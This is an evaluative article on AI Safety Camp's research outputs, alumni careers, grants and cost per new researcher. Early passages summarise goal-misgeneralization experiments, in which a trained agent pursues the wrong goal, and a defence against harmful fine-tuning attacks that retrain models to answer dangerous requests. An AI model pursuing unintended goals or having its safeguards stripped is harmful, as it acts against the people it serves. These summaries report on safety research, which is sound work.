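One of them, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), came from the 5th edition, held the same year. It showed that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for success and adjusts its behaviour to earn more, can keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to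 go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The team found similar failures in other games. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Another agent, rewarded only for opening chests, collected more keys than it could use. These were small agents in simple games, but they gave researchers concrete cases of a failure that had been mainly a theoretical worry.

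Langosco and colleagues thank the camp's organisers for bringing them together, and the camp paid for part of the work. Four people from the original team trained the CoinRun agent. David Krueger, a researcher at Cambridge, joined after the first preprint and proposed the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. Under this definition, an agent has misgeneralised its goal if its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for one following a policy with no goal, but it still earns little of the intended reward. The camp can therefore claim much of the credit for the team and its central experiment, but not for the formal definition.

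Other researchers built on the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated it and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent pursued the coin correctly after it continued learning in the changed levels without information about rewards there.

A team from the 9th edition worked on defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a safe language model on harmful examples until it answers dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the model can do this, and the developer can no longer intervene. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the information that makes this retraining easy. Their method trains the model to predict harmful text badly while still handling harmless text well. It also pushes the model's internal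 activations on harmful text towards random noise.

They tested the method on a small version of Meta's Llama 2, using up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. The defended model stayed at 0.13 or below, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. But stronger attacks can still succeed, as can attacks that use a different set of harmful questions from the defender's training data. The second weakness matters more in practice, because a defender can't know which questions an attacker will use. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, places the method among defences that try to make harmful information harder to recover, rather than just keeping a model's answers safe on the surface.

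The camp's share of this work is harder to establish, because Rosati and colleagues do not mention the camp in their acknowledgements. But the team released an earlier paper that set out criteria for such a defence in February 2024, while the camp's 9th edition was running. Representation noising followed in May. Kai Williams, a co-author, called the camp a way into AI safety that probably wouldn't have existed otherwise.

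AI Standards Lab grew out of an 8th-edition project to draft text for the technical standards that support the European Union's AI Act. Ariel Gil, who attended that edition and went on to work at the lab, said in January 2025 that without the project the standards would be "a lot weaker". Gil is not a neutral judge, and one group's influence on a standard is difficult to isolate. Ellen lists $594,000 in grants for the project, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, which had refused to fund the camp itself.

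Leong's project in the 10th edition, in 2025, was about AI systems that could give wise advice. Leong first planned to build them through imitation learning, in which a system copies examples of good behaviour, but dropped this restriction during the camp and decided to help build a research field around the subject. Leong credits teammates with new ideas and useful reading, and later won a place on a fellowship in technical AI governance. The clearest result so far is this change in Leong's plans, which is a reasonable result for three months of part-time work but much harder to value than a paper. AI Safety Camp reports that other projects in the same edition led to publications, follow-up grants and full-time jobs.

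### Careers and new organisations

In January 2025, Ellen counted 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 organisations founded by alumni. About 400 people had completed the camp by then. The accompanying list shows 29 ordinary jobs and at least 16 founders, plus scholars, interns and a contractor, so the 43 presumably includes some founders or temporary posts. The list covers only the positions the organisers know about.

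An organisation founded by an alumnus did not necessarily come about because of the camp. Ellen names only three organisations that grew out of conversations there: AI Standards Lab, the consultancy Arb Research, and AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field. JJ Hepburn, who worked at AI Safety Support after attending the 3rd edition, thinks the camp brought forward full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months.

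Apollo Research is the strongest example in the list. Both co-founders and four other staff members had attended the camp. Two of the six, Bushnaq and co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, took part in the 6th edition and describe very different effects. Bushnaq thinks that without it he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and might never have started. His camp project continued for two years, first with LTFF funding and then at Apollo.

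Commenting on AI Safety Camp's appeal in early 2024, Hobbhahn said he had learned a lot and that the camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, but that MATS, the more selective program, had affected him more. There is therefore strong reason to credit the camp for Bushnaq's career, but much less reason to credit it for Apollo's existence.

The organisers consider jobs at OpenAI "net negative" and have serious concerns about jobs at other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can. Ellen's list includes a job at OpenAI, a job and two internships at Google DeepMind, and a contract at Anthropic. Donors who share the organisers' view should subtract at least the OpenAI job from the camp's successes, though those who think safety researchers do useful work inside these companies would count it in the camp's favour.

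### Grants to camp projects

While it was giving the camp nothing in its main rounds, from 2022 to 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $572,000 for three projects with roots there:

| Project | 2022 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling Cooperation | $83,000 | none | $83,000 |
| Limits of AGI control | $170,000 | $135,000 | $305,000 |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | none | $184,000 | $184,000 |
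| **Total** | **$253,000** | **$319,000** | **$572,000** |

Modeling Cooperation, which develops mathematical models of cooperation, started in the camp's 3rd edition. SFF began supporting it in 2019, two years before making its first grant to the camp.

More than half of the money was for Ellen's own project on the limits of AGI control. Ellen traces the project to the camp's 7th edition, but it is little evidence of how well the camp trains newcomers. Without it, the total is $267,000. Some of that was for Holtman Systems Research, which shared the 2024 grant with AI Standards Lab in proportions SFF does not list. SFF also recommended $269,000 for Holtman Systems Research alone in 2023. Including that grant would bring the three-year total to $841,000, but it was not for the camp's project.

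Even $267,000 would have paid for four minimal editions of the camp. SFF may have been right to wait until projects had proved themselves, since most camp projects never grow into organisations. But somebody has to support them before anyone knows which ones will, and for much of this period the organisers did so by working unpaid.

Ellen also reports that camp projects have raised $1.4 million in total. This shows that funders wanted some of the work to continue, but about half of the money came from SFF, so the total partly reflects SFF's own earlier judgements.

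### Arb Research's estimate

The organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 to assess the camp's effect on careers. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp, so they left the investigation to Sam Holton, who had no connection with it. Yagudin was still a co-author, and both directors and the organisers could comment before publication. Holton and Yagudin published the assessment in January 2024 and disclosed these conflicts. They also cited Leech as an example of a typical researcher the camp had produced.

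Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from all editions and received 24 replies, about 10 percent of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such a survey, so Holton and Yagudin also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the 4th, 5th and 6th editions.

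Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight, or 7.9 percent. They estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and gave this range a 70 percent probability.

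With only eight cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at about 4 to 15 percent, and it doesn't account for doubt about whether the camp caused the change. Holton and Yagudin also calculated a much lower figure from the survey, 4 of 249 participants, or 1.6 percent, by assuming that the camp made no such difference to anyone who didn't reply.

To find the cost of each new researcher, they divided a year's budget by the number of participants who become researchers. They assumed 100 participants and took the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. The most optimistic case is $60,000 / (10% × 100) = $6,000, and the most pessimistic is $300,000 / (5% × 100) = $60,000:

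| Yearly budget | 10% become researchers | 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The organisers quoted the two middle results, $12,000 and $30,000, in their appeal. By comparison, LTFF's grants for people developing their research skills averaged $53,000 a year, and supporting a researcher for a year cost it about $80,000.

The cost per researcher varies a good deal with the inputs. The 10th edition cost $189,000, or $18,900 to $37,800 per researcher if 100 people took part. The 9th had 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. A $60,000 edition with that many people would cost about $3,800 to $7,500 per researcher. At the 1.6 percent rate, the range for 100 participants is about $37,000 to $187,000.

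The formula also combines results from editions between 2020 and 2022, which used the old format, with budgets for new editions. An edition run on only $60,000, close to the minimal budget, would probably produce fewer researchers than a full one, so the $6,000 estimate looks too low. Holton wanted to repeat the analysis on a newer edition, which would have partly fixed this problem.

When a commenter suggested comparing the camp with other training programs, Holton converted the result into years of research, adjusted for quality and for how soon the work would happen. Holton first got 333 years per $1 million. The commenter pointed out that the other estimates discounted future work by 20 percent a year and gave research engineers a tenth of the weight of scientists. Holton then cut the figure to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that.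 A cost per researcher leaves out these assumptions about the value of each researcher's work.

Holton judged the camp favourably, guessing that producing new researchers was worth more than giving established ones extra money, partly because newcomers might later find support from universities, companies or governments. If they rely on the same few charitable funders instead, the camp adds to the competition for grants.

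### Papers, careers and the comparison with MATS

A critic of AI Safety Camp's 2024 appeal pointed out that all but two of the papers the organisers listed dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the newer papers appeared in what the critic called a second-tier journal, and the other in a conference workshop. The critic thought this was a poor result, given that the latest edition alone had 52 participants.

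Bushnaq replied that the organisers had listed only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had not fallen much. Linsefors said that most of the camp's value lay in what participants learned, and that alumni had later published plenty of work that was not on the list. These are good reasons not to judge the camp by its direct publications alone, but they also make it harder to say what would count as evidence of decline. Ellen did say that a fall in papers, grants and jobs from earlier to later editions would be concerning. Representation noising came out a few months after this exchange and is a better paper than the critic might have expected from the new format, but one paper can't settle whether the camp has declined.

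The critic also objected to counting researchers at all, because a few people produce most of the value in research. Eight new researchers could be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Linsefors agreed that this was important and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but was unsure how many of them would have succeeded without it.

Many alumni say the camp saved them time. Gil thinks it brought full-time work in AI safety forward by at least a year, and Hepburn and Bushnaq give similar accounts. If this is the usual effect, it is more useful to ask what an extra year of someone's work is worth than whether the camp created a researcher. LTFF's price for such a year is about $80,000, which is more than Arb's most pessimistic estimate of the cost per researcher. But a beginner's year is probably worth less than the average LTFF grantee's, and someone still has to pay the beginner's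 salary.

Other programs can claim some of the same careers. In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, one alumnus said they did two rounds of MATS after the camp and then received a grant for independent research. If the camp and MATS each counted this person as a new researcher, donors would think they had paid for two researchers instead of one.

A MATS representative argued in the same discussion that its main effect was to speed up people who might have entered the field anyway. The representative wanted funders to judge each program by how well it handled its own stage of training, and thought a shortage of mentors held the field back more than a shortage of money. An organiser of the camp rejected the idea of fixed stages, saying that participants arrive with very different levels of experience and that one of the previous year's research leads had returned as an ordinary team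 member.

MATS is full-time and in person, and accepted about 15 percent of applicants at the time. Hobbhahn guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. One organiser put the camp's cost per participant at $600 to $3,000 and guessed that MATS spent about $50,000 per participant, which would make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper. Hobbhahn thought MATS had more impact overall and that the camp's projects were lower quality, but he considered the camp clearly worth continuing at its price. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.1 million for MATS in 2023 and 2024. The camp can take people who could not leave jobs or degrees for MATS, so those grants don't show that the camp was a worse use of money.

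A few participants may have been worse off for attending. Linsefors mentioned one person who regretted joining because the time would have been better spent learning other things. Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp had no such negative effects. Very few of their respondents reported a bad experience, but people who left the field were probably less likely to answer.

Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them. Arb was to include the results in a second report but does not appear to have published one. There seems to have been no later outside evaluation of the camp, including of the research-lead format it has used since.
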